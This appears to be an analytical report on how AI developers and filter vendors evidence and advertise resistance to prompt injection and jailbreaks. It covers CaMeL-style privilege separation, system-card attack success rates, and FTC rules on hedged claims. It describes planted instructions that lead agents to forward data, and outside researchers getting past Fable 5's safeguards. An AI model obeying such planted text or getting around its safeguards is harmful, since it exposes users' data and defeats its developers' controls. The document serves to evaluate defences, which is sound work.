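UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* proposes measuring how much effort an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. To estimate the remaining risk, a developer would combine that measurement with a model of how many attackers would give up. The developer would update that estimate after release with information from sources such as a bounty. A buyer would learn more from "skilled testers needed forty hours" than from "blocks 99%", because the first describes the attacker as well as the product. But the institute's worked example uses a hypothetical developer, and estimates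 of how many real criminals would give up are bound to be rough.

### Certificates and bans on publishing tests

A certificate is useful if its standard covers the quality the vendor advertises. LifeLock's certificates covered less than the company had promised. Since prompt injection has no agreed test like the one for spoof detection, a certificate of resistance would be only as good as the test its issuer devised.

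Certifiers also have to decide how much of the test to publish. Vendors can train their products to pass if the attacks are public, but buyers can't judge how hard the test was if they are secret. According to techUK (2024), a trade association, the UK AI Security Institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation and publishes only selected results. It does not intend its evaluations to label systems "safe" or "unsafe". A vendor that wrote "tested by the UK AI Security Institute" as if this meant approval would risk making a misleading establishment claim.

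Some vendors' contracts forbid customers to publish test results, so the public record will contain mostly tests whose results the vendor liked. The vendor could then truthfully say that no independent study had broken its product, but this would be very weak evidence that the product resists attack.

Terms of service can have a similar effect without mentioning publication. Researchers who attack a model to test it may break rules against misuse and lose their accounts, and some fear being sued. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined the policies of seven leading developers and found that none fully protected outside research. Some developers run access programmes for researchers, but a developer that chooses the participants can exclude its harshest critics.

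In 2003 a New York court stopped Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, from telling customers that they could not publish reviews or test results without its permission. The court objected because the wording implied that the ban came from a law or regulation rather than from the company, so the decision does not outlaw every such clause. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard-form contracts that stop individual customers from publishing their assessments of a product, but it does not help a corporation that negotiated its own contract for an injection filter.

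Vendors have good reason to ask for a delay, because publishing a working attack before they can fix the weakness puts users at risk. This risk doesn't justify a permanent ban on publishing how many attacks succeeded. A corporate buyer can ask for the right to test the product and share the results after a fixed period. If the vendor refuses, the buyer should give little weight to a lack of bad reviews.

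### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

All these tests measure how often an attacker can fool the model. A designer can also limit what the agent can do, so that an attacker who fools the model does less harm. For example, an agent with no access to a bank account can't transfer money out of it, even if planted text persuades the model to try.

David C recommends this approach. He wants designers to rely more on fixed rules outside the model and less on keeping malicious text away from it. He cites a principle from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's powers should drop to those of the person whose information it is processing. While an email agent is reading a stranger's message, it should be able to do only what its user would let that stranger do.

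AI agents can be designed to separate privileges, as operating systems have long done. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) explains that most such designs give one component the power to act and make another handle untrusted material. If no text can pass from the second component to the first, planted text cannot override the task. Detectors and special training don't guarantee this, though they may do well against a fixed list of attacks.

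CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in March 2025, is the best-known design of this kind. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the notes of Tuesday's meeting and email a summary to a colleague. CaMeL divides the work as follows:

1. A planning model reads the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program that finds the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague.
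2. An ordinary piece of software, the interpreter, runs this program one step at a time.
3. When the program needs somebody to read the notes, the interpreter passes them to a separate model that has no tools. This model can write a summary but cannot send it anywhere.
4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and the people allowed to read it. Before each action, it checks the labels against security rules and blocks any action that breaks them.

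An attacker might plant an instruction in the notes to forward the user's bank statements. Even if this completely fools the reading model, the statements won't be forwarded, because the program has no step for forwarding them and the planning model never receives the instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can only follow a plan that depends on the user's request and other trusted information.

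The labels are needed because an attacker could misuse a step already in the plan. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that planted text can still change the data the reading model returns. A general permission to use a tool would not prevent this harm. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system allowed to send email, where a planted instruction could still leak sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL's rules can block such a message if the recipient has no right to read the data.

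A claim based on this design is easier to check than a claim of resistance. "Text in an incoming email cannot add a step to the agent's plan" describes a feature, like Zoom's encryption, whereas resistance only shows under attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) takes three requirements for the check that enforces such a design from 1970s computer security. The check must apply to every action, be tamper-proof and be small enough to verify. The vendor still needs ordinary tests, because programmers can make mistakes when implementing a sound design.

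### What CaMeL assumes

CaMeL trusts the user's request. Narisetty and colleagues note that if somebody tricks a user into pasting a stranger's text into the request, the system treats that text as the user's own. CaMeL also depends on people writing the security rules and labeling the data correctly. If a rule lets the agent send customer records to anyone, the interpreter will allow it.

The guarantee covers the system's actions but not the truth of what it writes. If the notes contain planted text, the user's colleague may still receive a false summary and act on it. The CaMeL paper also shows that some information can leak indirectly, in ways the rules don't catch.

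The guarantee can also fail when several agents work together, even if CaMeL protects each of them. One agent may include untrusted data in the instructions it gives another, and the second agent then trusts that data. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that a group of agents which can freely pass on what they read cannot maintain control-flow integrity. In their tests of five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without CaMeL and 0.2% when it protected each agent separately. All the remaining successes came from this weakness. No attack succeeded against an extended version of CaMeL that keeps instructions and data separate between agents.

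These tests used a fixed set of attacks, as most tests of such designs do. Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test on a related system, Progent, which checks each of an agent's actions against a set of rules. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The test used one small model and one basic attack, so the researchers say the result is consistent with fixed rules being harder to beat than detectors, but doesn't prove it. The stronger evidence for CaMeL is the argument from its design, which holds even if nobody has tried the right attack, provided its assumptions are true. An attacker will therefore look for a place where one of them is false.

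### What the guarantee costs

Narisetty and colleagues report that an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark of office, banking, messaging and travel work, compared with 84% without it. The agent also processed nearly three times as much text with CaMeL, which makes it more expensive to run. Many companies would accept the lower completion rate and higher cost for an agent with access to their payments.

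The drop in completed tasks was larger in harder settings. When Peters-Gill and colleagues gave groups of agents multi-step professional tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest models, the drop was 13.4 points. The extended version reduced completion by another 3.2 points on average.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planning model must write the whole plan before the system looks at the screen, so it must prepare for cookie notices, failed clicks and anything else that might appear. The average plan contained about 41 actions, compared with 5 for the simpler office tasks, and about half of each plan was never used. The system kept at most 57% of the performance of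 leading models. A deceptive web page could also still steer the agent towards the wrong one of its planned steps, and the researchers expect any protection against this to be probabilistic.

Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, co-wrote both papers, so neither counts as fully independent testing. But both report serious limitations, which is some reason to trust them.

CaMeL makes agents less useful because it prevents text that an agent finds along the way from adding steps to its plan, and users sometimes want such text to add steps. Someone who tells an agent to "do whatever my manager's email asks", for example, wants it to follow instructions in untrusted text. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper by researchers at IBM, Google, Microsoft and elsewhere whose designs deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary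 tasks, in exchange for security. A vendor that advertises such a guarantee should therefore report how many tasks the agent completes with the protection switched on.

### Whether anyone can eliminate prompt injection

In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", compared it to online scams, and said the nature of the problem makes firm guarantees difficult. David C had reached a similar conclusion for the National Cyber Security Centre earlier that month. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and do not enforce any separation between them.

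CaMeL is consistent with all of this. It adds the missing separation outside the model and leaves the model as easy to fool as before. The disagreement is mostly about how much usefulness to give up. OpenAI was writing about a browser agent meant to do almost anything a person can do online, and CaMeL's design would reduce the usefulness of that kind of agent the most. Even so, some of OpenAI's advice to users relies on similar limits. It suggests keeping the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, which works even if the agent is fooled. OpenAI also has the agent ask for confirmation before consequential actions such as purchases, but that protects only users who read the request carefully.

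David C goes further, concluding that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model at all. By the same reasoning, a vendor cannot justify the claim "stops prompt injection", even for a product with a sound design, because planted text can still corrupt what the agent reports. The vendor can make narrower promises, such as "cannot send files to anyone outside your company", provided the rules enforce them.

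Vendors cannot make the same kind of promise about jailbreaks. CaMeL trusts the user and protects them from third parties, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, and the harm is often in what the model writes rather than in any action it takes. A school can keep a homework tutor away from its email system, but the same method can't stop the tutor from writing out a full solution. To prevent that, the vendor has to rely on the model's training and on filters, and its evidence must come from tests.

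## What AI developers publish about prompt injection and jailbreaks

Most public results on resistance to attack come from the companies that sell the models. A developer usually releases a new model with an announcement for customers and a system card for specialists. Developers tend to put praise for the model in the announcement and percentages in the system card. Anthropic's cards are unusually detailed, so its claims are the easiest to check and criticize.

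### Opus 4.5 and the persistent attacker

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "sets a new standard in robustness to prompt injections". Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model claimed "the best robustness performance in the industry". The evidence for that comparison was a benchmark from Gray Swan, the company behind the March 2026 contest. Gray Swan had collected attacks from thousands of people in its online arena and kept a set that worked on several models.

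The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that an attacker succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92%. These benchmark results support Anthropic's claim to be ahead of these rivals, although an attacker with a hundred attempts would usually have succeeded against its model too.

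If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 38% of the time in ten attempts and about 99% of the time in a hundred. The measured rate is close to this for ten attempts but far lower for a hundred, so some of the attackers' goals were evidently much harder than others. When the first ten attempts at a goal failed, the next ninety also failed more than half the time, which implies an average chance of success of only about 0.65% for each further attempt. Opus 4.5 protected its users well against some attacks and badly against others, and a buyer can't tell which from an average.

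Anthropic charted this benchmark twice in the card, once for indirect prompt injection alone and once with direct injection and jailbreaks added. Success rates were higher in the combined chart, so anyone who quotes a percentage from the card needs to say which kinds of attack it covers.

Anthropic tested its browser extension against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts at each web environment. The attack success rate was 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the extension's original safeguards and 1.4% with new ones. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reported the result as 1%. That rate applies to the extension with the new safeguards, so a company building its own browser agent on Opus 4.5 would have started from the model's 8.0% rate.

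The original safeguards had made no clear difference to Opus 4.5. The gap was 0.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance, since each figure came from between 2,200 and 3,200 attempts. Anthropic could truthfully have advertised that version of the extension as having "added protection against prompt injection", even though the addition would have done little for this model.

The announcement gave the share of attempts that succeeded, but not the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded, which would have been more useful to someone worried about a persistent attacker. Another Anthropic model judged the attempts. The company said this grader caught nearly every success but sometimes counted a failed attempt as a success, so the true rates were probably a little lower.

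### From zero to 78.6% in three months

The Opus 4.5 card also reported a test in which the model operated a computer through its screen with step-by-step reasoning switched on. No attack succeeded in up to 200 attempts per scenario, even without added safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the test had become too easy and promised stronger attacks.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to VentureBeat, no attack on the model succeeded in a coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, with reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

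The newer model may have been much worse than the older one, but the two screen results aren't enough to show that. If Anthropic had strengthened the attacks as promised, the test had also become harder, which could explain some or all of the difference.

The percentages also look more precise than they are. Anthropic later said its screen test had 14 scenarios, which fits the earlier results, since 78.6% is 11 of 14 and 57.1% is 8 of 14. The safeguards' apparent benefit of 21 percentage points therefore came from three scenarios. Even a perfect score on 14 independent scenarios would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 19%.

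### What the zero for Opus 5 assumes

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, is better evidence of progress because it reports the same tests for Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded with reasoning on, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 4.8 with safeguards | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with safeguards |
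|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 2.09% (15 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer screen | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 5.11% (8 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browser | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 0.08% (1 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The Decoder reported the browser result under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But the result of zero successful attacks depends on a setting called auto mode, which combines two safeguards. Programs that Anthropic calls probes inspect what the agent reads, and a separate filter blocks dangerous actions. Without these safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

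Most of the resistance also came from auto mode, which cut the failures of Opus 4.8 from 81 scenarios to one, and those of another model, Mythos 5, from 71 to none. With auto mode on, about one attempt in 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8 and none succeeded against Opus 5, a difference far too small to show that the newer model is safer in that setting.

The probes still protect customers who use Claude Cowork, the product in this test, without auto mode. Anthropic left that configuration out because it wanted to compare the bare model with its safest setting. The attack success rate for those customers is presumably between zero and 3.70%, but the card doesn't report it.

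If the 129 scenarios are independent trials, zero successes are still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, so an attacker with ten attempts per scenario might succeed in up to roughly one in 43 similar scenarios. Counting all 1,290 attempts as independent would lower the limit to about 0.23%, but attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together.

The test was otherwise demanding. Professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, Anthropic kept the environments out of the model's training, and a program in each environment checked whether the attack had worked. Anthropic also chose environments in which the agent was certain to see the planted text. But the test used only ten attempts per scenario, compared with 200 in the other two tests.

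The coding results need more caution. Anthropic presents them as a test against adaptive attackers, but the automated attacker had learned on an earlier set of models, so it hadn't adapted to Opus 5. If that earlier set included Opus 4.8, some of the improvement from 7.03% to 0.56% would reflect the attacker's practice on the older model.

Anthropic could describe this improvement as a 92% fall in the share of attempts that succeeded, or as a 43% fall, from 23 to 13, in the number of scenarios with at least one success. The 43% figure is more relevant to a company whose attackers can keep trying, though an advertisement would naturally use the 92% figure.

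A model's score on one surface was also a poor guide to its score on another. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an outside prompt injection benchmark by Gray Swan. A month later, in the company's browser test, the same model failed in 71 of 129 scenarios without safeguards. Sonnet 5, a less capable model, failed in nine. Anthropic calls Opus 5 its "most robust Opus-class model", a claim that doesn't cover Sonnet 5, which did better in both the browser and coding tests.

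### A new benchmark and a new scale

The attack success rates of 33.6% for Opus 4.5 and 2.0% for Opus 5 are not directly comparable because they come from different tests. Anthropic stopped reporting results on the older Gray Swan benchmark in mid-2026 because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. The replacement, also built with Gray Swan, uses 1,130 attacks in 28 new scenarios, and Anthropic reports results for up to 15 attempts instead of up to 100.

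Replacing the old test was reasonable, since a test that every new model passes can't show which is better. It is also less suspicious than dropping a test on which a vendor's models do badly. But readers can now measure progress only between models that took the same test. On the new benchmark, an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. With a single attempt, it fell from 0.5% to 0.2%. Anthropic ran its own models without added safeguards in this test.

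The wording of a claim can also differ between a system card and an announcement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) told customers that the model was "more resistant than Opus 5 to prompt injection". The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 is weaker. It reports that the model did "similarly or better" on every prompt injection test, which allows for ties. It also includes a warning, missing from the announcement, that the model is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions.

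In November, Anthropic made a general claim about its newest models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" and gives them as the reason everyone can use it. A reader could reasonably take "strong" as a statement about test results, because Anthropic uses it to explain why it considers the product fit for public release. Without that context, the word might be puffery.

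### OpenAI, Google and Meta

Anthropic also published results for its competitors on the new benchmark. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
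| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A vendor's test of its rivals deserves suspicion, but some of Anthropic's choices here worked against its own model. Anthropic turned off its own added safeguards and tested the other models through their public services, which may have had safeguards running. The UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and other developers helped build the benchmark. A single attack attempt succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, a higher success rate than attackers achieved against Opus 5 when allowed fifteen attempts.

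Other features may have helped Claude. Anthropic says its browser environments never appeared in training, but its description of this benchmark doesn't say the same. Developers also received the attacks on their own models after the earlier contest, and training on those should help models resist similar ones. The small gaps mean little. If the rates are averages over the 28 scenarios, the difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is less than a fifth of one scenario. The gap between 2.0% and 16.5% is much harder to dismiss.

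OpenAI's three versions of GPT-5.6 range from 20.0% to 43.9%, so a claim that "GPT-5.6 resists prompt injection" would need separate evidence for each version. OpenAI's post about attacking its own Atlas browser gave no success rate, so customers can't compare Atlas with Anthropic's browser extension on that measure.

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was also tested, but Anthropic warns against a direct comparison because participants in the contest that supplied the attacks had been targeting that model, which made some of the attacks more likely to work on it. A separate benchmark, listed in Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, put Gemini 3.1 Pro at 29.6% in May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex at 27.2%, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 at 16.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 10.7% (lower is better). This supports Anthropic's lead over Google and OpenAI, though the percentages come from a different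 test and, with one exception, different models.

Meta's Muse Spark was the most resistant model not made by Anthropic. Meta could advertise that its model is harder to attack than GPT-5.6, but it would be relying on a competitor's figure. To have a reasonable basis for the claim, Meta would need to know how the test was run and whether the result holds for the version it sells.

None of these figures for OpenAI, Google and Meta came from the company that made the model. In February 2026, VentureBeat presented Anthropic as the only AI developer that publishes such figures. The others may test just as much. OpenAI, for example, must have results from the program it trained to attack Atlas.

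### What a filter adds

Anthropic's own probes do much the same job as an add-on filter, and its results for them show how much a filter's benefit depends on the model and the surface.

The probes prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.8 in the coding test, and about 28% when the same model operated a computer screen. In the coding test with Mythos 5, the success rate fell only from 0.45% to 0.41%, and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded rose from 8 to 11. When Opus 5 operated a screen without step-by-step reasoning, the success rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43%. Anthropic attributes the increase to chance, since it came from one extra success in 2,800 attempts.

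A filter vendor with these results could cite a real test to advertise that its product "stops 70% of successful attacks". A customer using a different model, or the same model on another surface, might see less than half that reduction. The benefit is also harder to detect with a more resistant model, because few attacks are left for the filter to stop.

A model developer has an advantage over a company that sells add-on filters, because it controls both the model and its own filter and can test the two together before each release. An add-on seller can still produce good evidence by testing its filter with several widely used models and reporting the results for each model separately.

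### Jailbreaks

For jailbreaks, Anthropic publishes fewer success rates and more about testers' hours and the severity of what they found.

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced Fable 5 as a model "we've made safe for general use". In the system card, Anthropic wrote that breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Three days after the launch, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to suspend both models.

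Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

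Whether this disproves "extremely difficult" depends on what the safeguards were meant to stop. Anthropic had set them to block many probably harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, to leave a margin for error. It says the Amazon researchers got past the safeguards only within that margin. The distinction is technically fair, but a customer who read "made safe" in the announcement could not have known where the margin ended.

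The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases". That figure covers only the one technique the filter was trained to recognise, although it closely resembles the sample claim "blocks 99% of prompt injections". Anthropic doesn't give the number of cases or say who wrote them. It also admits that the new filter blocks more harmless coding requests, but doesn't give a rate.

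The same post says that researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agree that the safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". An endorsement from government testers is likely to impress buyers more than the company's own praise. It would be better evidence if CAISI had published which attacks it tried and how often they failed.

Anthropic also disputed a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. Kovacs, an editor at SecurityWeek, reports that the company examined the researcher's examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and others contained only general, already public information. The company also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had obtained dangerous material from it. Outsiders can't check this review because only Anthropic has the records.

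### Testers' hours and severity grades

For Opus 5, Anthropic gave outside testers a set of harmful cybersecurity tasks and asked them to get past the safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using a method Anthropic does not expect to carry over easily to other tasks. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Gray Swan ran an automated attacker with 150 attempts per task and also completed none. All three tested an earlier version of the model, though Anthropic is confident the results hold for the final version.

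Reporting hours is a step towards measuring attackers' effort, as the UK AI Security Institute recommends. But these hours measure how long the testers worked, not how long a jailbreak takes. The 16 hours without a success show only that those testers would have needed longer. The two firms' combined 116 hours are about three weeks' work for one person, and a hundred curious users could match that by spending just over an hour each.

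The result also depends on what testers look for. In a bug bounty for its jailbreak filters, Anthropic asked researchers to find universal jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful answers. A company can truthfully report that such a bounty found no universal jailbreak while users still find narrower ones. When Opus 5 launched, Anthropic was still setting up a separate bounty for prompt injection, so customers could buy the model before that bounty had produced any evidence.

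In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks, developed with partners that include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The grades run from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical, and each is meant to be several times more serious than the last. The grade depends on four questions:

- how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have
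- how many different harmful tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find out about it

If a jailbreak adds nothing to what existing tools can do, it receives CJS-0 and is not scored further. The Amazon finding would probably receive CJS-0, since other models could do the same things. But the government had considered the finding serious enough to restrict two products, so the scale does not determine how much risk the public should accept.

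A jailbreak's grade can also fall without any change to the product. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that reveals a famous software flaw from 2021. It would have been severe before anyone else knew about the flaw, but it would be no use to an attacker today. This makes sense as a measure of harm, but it also means that a developer's record of "severe" jailbreaks can improve because its competitors' models have become more dangerous.

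Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Opus 5 or Opus 5.5. There could still be any number of jailbreaks graded "high", the next level down on its own scale. A developer that grades its own failures also has an interest in the outcome, though the draft limits the effect of this somewhat by allowing staff to raise the calculated grade but not lower it.

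Users can sometimes get help with harmful requests without a jailbreak. In a test of straightforward harmful requests in seven languages, Opus 5 responded harmlessly 96.34% of the time when accessed directly, as software developers do. In Anthropic's consumer app, which gives the model extra safety instructions, the figure was 98.54%. With direct access, about one harmful request in 27 got some help from the model, before the further safeguards Anthropic uses in its products. A buyer who asked only whether the model could be jailbroken would miss these failures.

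### Why publishing a failure rate can backfire

Anthropic published Opus 4.5's result on Gray Swan's benchmark, which was the best of the models tested. The Decoder wrote in its headline that the model beat its rivals but "still falls to strong attacks alarmingly often". A developer that kept its results private would not have supplied the numbers for that headline. VentureBeat praised Anthropic for disclosing the Opus 4.6 results but opened its article with the 78.6% breach rate.

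The law adds to this disadvantage, because a percentage is easier to challenge than vague praise. A cautious lawyer or press officer would therefore advise leaving the number out.

Not every disclosure brings bad press, however. The zero for Opus 5 led to a headline suggesting that Anthropic may have solved the problem. An October 2026 headline about Claude Haiku 5.5, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026), was also flattering and included no percentage. Bad press seems to follow numbers that sound high, even when every competitor's number is higher. A few headlines also don't show that disclosure loses a company any customers, and corporate buyers may well prefer a seller that admits to 4.7% over one that discloses no figure.

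Developers have a reason to publish selectively if they are praised for good results and bad ones cause alarm. They can report results for one attack attempt instead of a hundred, only for the surface where the model does best, or only with every safeguard on. Anthropic has mostly resisted this by publishing results with and without safeguards, but readers can see what a developer chose only if it also reports the alternatives.

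A developer that doesn't publish its own figures also risks having someone else publish them. The most detailed public comparison of GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark on prompt injection comes from Anthropic, which chose the settings and wrote the commentary. OpenAI and Meta could respond by releasing their own results for the same benchmark, with their safeguards on and off.

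## Whether hedged wording escapes accountability

Most vendors qualify their claims somewhere, and a qualification is useful when it states the limits of what was tested. "Stopped all 1,290 attempts in our browser test, with both safeguards on" is a narrower claim than "stops prompt injection", and a buyer can see how much narrower. "Helps stop prompt injection" is also weaker, but a buyer can't tell by how much. A reader can ask what result would prove a hedged claim wrong. One successful attack in that browser test would refute the first claim, but it's hard to imagine any result that would refute "helps stop prompt injection".

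### "Helps prevent" and "designed to resist"

FTC staff wrote the *Health Products Compliance Guidance* for sellers of supplements, medicines and health apps. It calls vague qualifying terms inadequate, so a seller cannot make up for weak evidence by writing that a product "may" have a benefit or "helps" achieve it. In one example, a company with two seriously limited studies advertises that "promising, preliminary" research shows its supplement "may be effective" against cholesterol. The staff doubt that any of these words would convey how weak the studies are. Buyers may even take "promising" and "preliminary" as praise.

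A buyer who reads that a filter "helps prevent prompt injection" will probably expect it to stop a good share of attacks. To support the claim, the vendor needs to test attacks on the same product with and without the filter and show a reduction large enough to matter. Anthropic's original browser safeguards would not support it, because they cut successful attacks on Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%. With enough test attacks, a vendor might show that a drop this small was real, but few customers would pay for it. The health guidance likewise calls for results that are meaningful to consumers as well as statistically significant.

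Two hedges in one phrase did not save Henry Schein, whose brochure promised encryption that "can help keep patient records safe and secure".

A vendor that says its email agent is "designed to resist" attacks needs the same evidence as one that says its agent "resists" them. The first wording describes what the engineers intended, so it could be literally true of a product that stops no attacks. But the FTC looks at what buyers understand, and buyers will assume that the design works. The phrase is more useful when the vendor names the design. For example, "designed so that text in an email cannot add a step to the agent's plan" describes a feature that an expert can check.

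The health guidance has no force of law, and parts of it do not suit security. It generally expects randomised trials on people, and no such trial exists for an injection filter. A law-firm critique, *Misguided The FTC Attempts to Redefine the Law With Its Health Products*, argues that the staff are trying to raise the standard of evidence after several courts refused to. That complaint is about how much proof sellers need, but the advice on vague words rests on the net impression, which matters for every product the FTC regulates. The advice also suits security because buyers of filters, like buyers of supplements, cannot easily tell whether the product worked. Corporate security teams may read "helps" more sceptically than supplement buyers do, but that is an untested guess.

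### "Up to 99%"

In 2012 the FTC settled with five sellers of replacement windows over energy-savings claims they could not support. One of them, Winchester Industries, the maker of Bristol windows, had pledged to cut customers' heating and cooling use by at least 47%. The agency also commissioned an experiment on a Bristol advertisement that read "PROVEN TO SAVE UP TO 47% ON YOUR HEATING AND COOLING BILLS!"

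In Hastak and Murphy's (2012) *Effects of a Bristol Windows Advertisement with an “Up To” Savings Claim*, interviewers showed the advertisement to 360 homeowners in shopping malls in five states. Each person saw one of three versions, chosen at random. The first was the original with some clutter removed, the second left out "up to", and the third kept "up to" and added a box at the bottom that read "The average Bristol Windows owner saves about 25% on heating and cooling bills." The interviewer then took the advertisement away and asked what it had said. The results cover the 344 people who could identify the product and brand.

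| Response | "Up to 47%" | "47%" | "Up to 47%" plus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said the advertisement promised 47%, without "up to" | 45.6% | 58.3% | 36.5% |
| Said it promised "up to 47%" | 26.3% | 8.7% | 29.6% |
| Took it to mean that at least half of users would save about 47% | 48.2% | 40.9% | 46.1% |
| Average saving they personally expected users to see | 37.1% | 38.2% | 36.2% |

Nearly half of those who saw "up to 47%" thought the advertisement promised at least half of users a 47% saving. Removing "up to" made no statistically significant difference to that share and hardly changed the savings people expected. The FTC took the study as support for its view that a seller who writes "up to" should be able to show that buyers are likely to get the maximum under normal circumstances.

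The study does not prove that "up to" has no effect. With about 115 people in each group, chance could produce a difference of nearly 13 percentage points, and the fall from 58.3% to 45.6% is just under that. The word "proven" may also have made people more confident in the number. Still, the average saving people expected differed by only about a percentage point with and without "up to", so the phrase did very little to lower expectations.

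The FTC's orders against the window companies were stricter than its general view. To make "up to" claims again, the companies had to show that "all or almost all" customers were likely to get the maximum. Arnold & Porter's *What Is the FTC Up To* (2012) notes that the agency called this "fencing-in" relief, meaning extra restrictions on companies it had already accused, and did not present it as the rule for other products. An AI vendor therefore shouldn't assume either that the stricter test applies to it or that "up to" protects it.

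"Up to" is more misleading for a security product than for a window. A homeowner's savings vary with the house and the weather, but an attacker deliberately looks for the conditions in which the filter does worst, so the best result is the one a buyer can least rely on. When Dhouib and colleagues tested Gemma with no defence, it withstood 99% of the attacks in one public collection and fewer than half of those in another, so the claim "blocks up to 99% of prompt injections" would have been literally true of a model with no protection.

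In the FTC's view, a vendor that claims its system "blocks up to 99%" of attacks needs to show that customers can normally expect about 99%, which is nearly as hard as supporting "blocks 99%". The vendor would do better to publish the range of results and explain what produced the highest and lowest.

### When a disclosure works

A disclosure has to be easy to notice and understand. The FTC guidance gives the example of nasal strips that reduce snoring but do not treat sleep apnea, a dangerous condition that often causes snoring. A statement right beside the snoring claim, in the same size of type, would probably be enough, but fine print at the bottom of the page would not. Online, the disclosure should be unavoidable, and FTC staff consider anything behind a hyperlink avoidable.

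A disclaimer can't fix a claim it contradicts, however prominent it is. The guidance describes an app whose seller promised that a phone's flashing lights would treat acne. Directly below, in the same size and colour, the seller wrote that the app was for entertainment and was not intended to treat any medical condition. Readers could hardly miss the disclaimer, but they could not believe both statements. Similarly, a vendor can't write "stops prompt injection" and then add that the product may not do so. It can write "stopped 99% of attacks in our email test" and add that it has not tested browsers, because the addition limits the claim without contradicting it.

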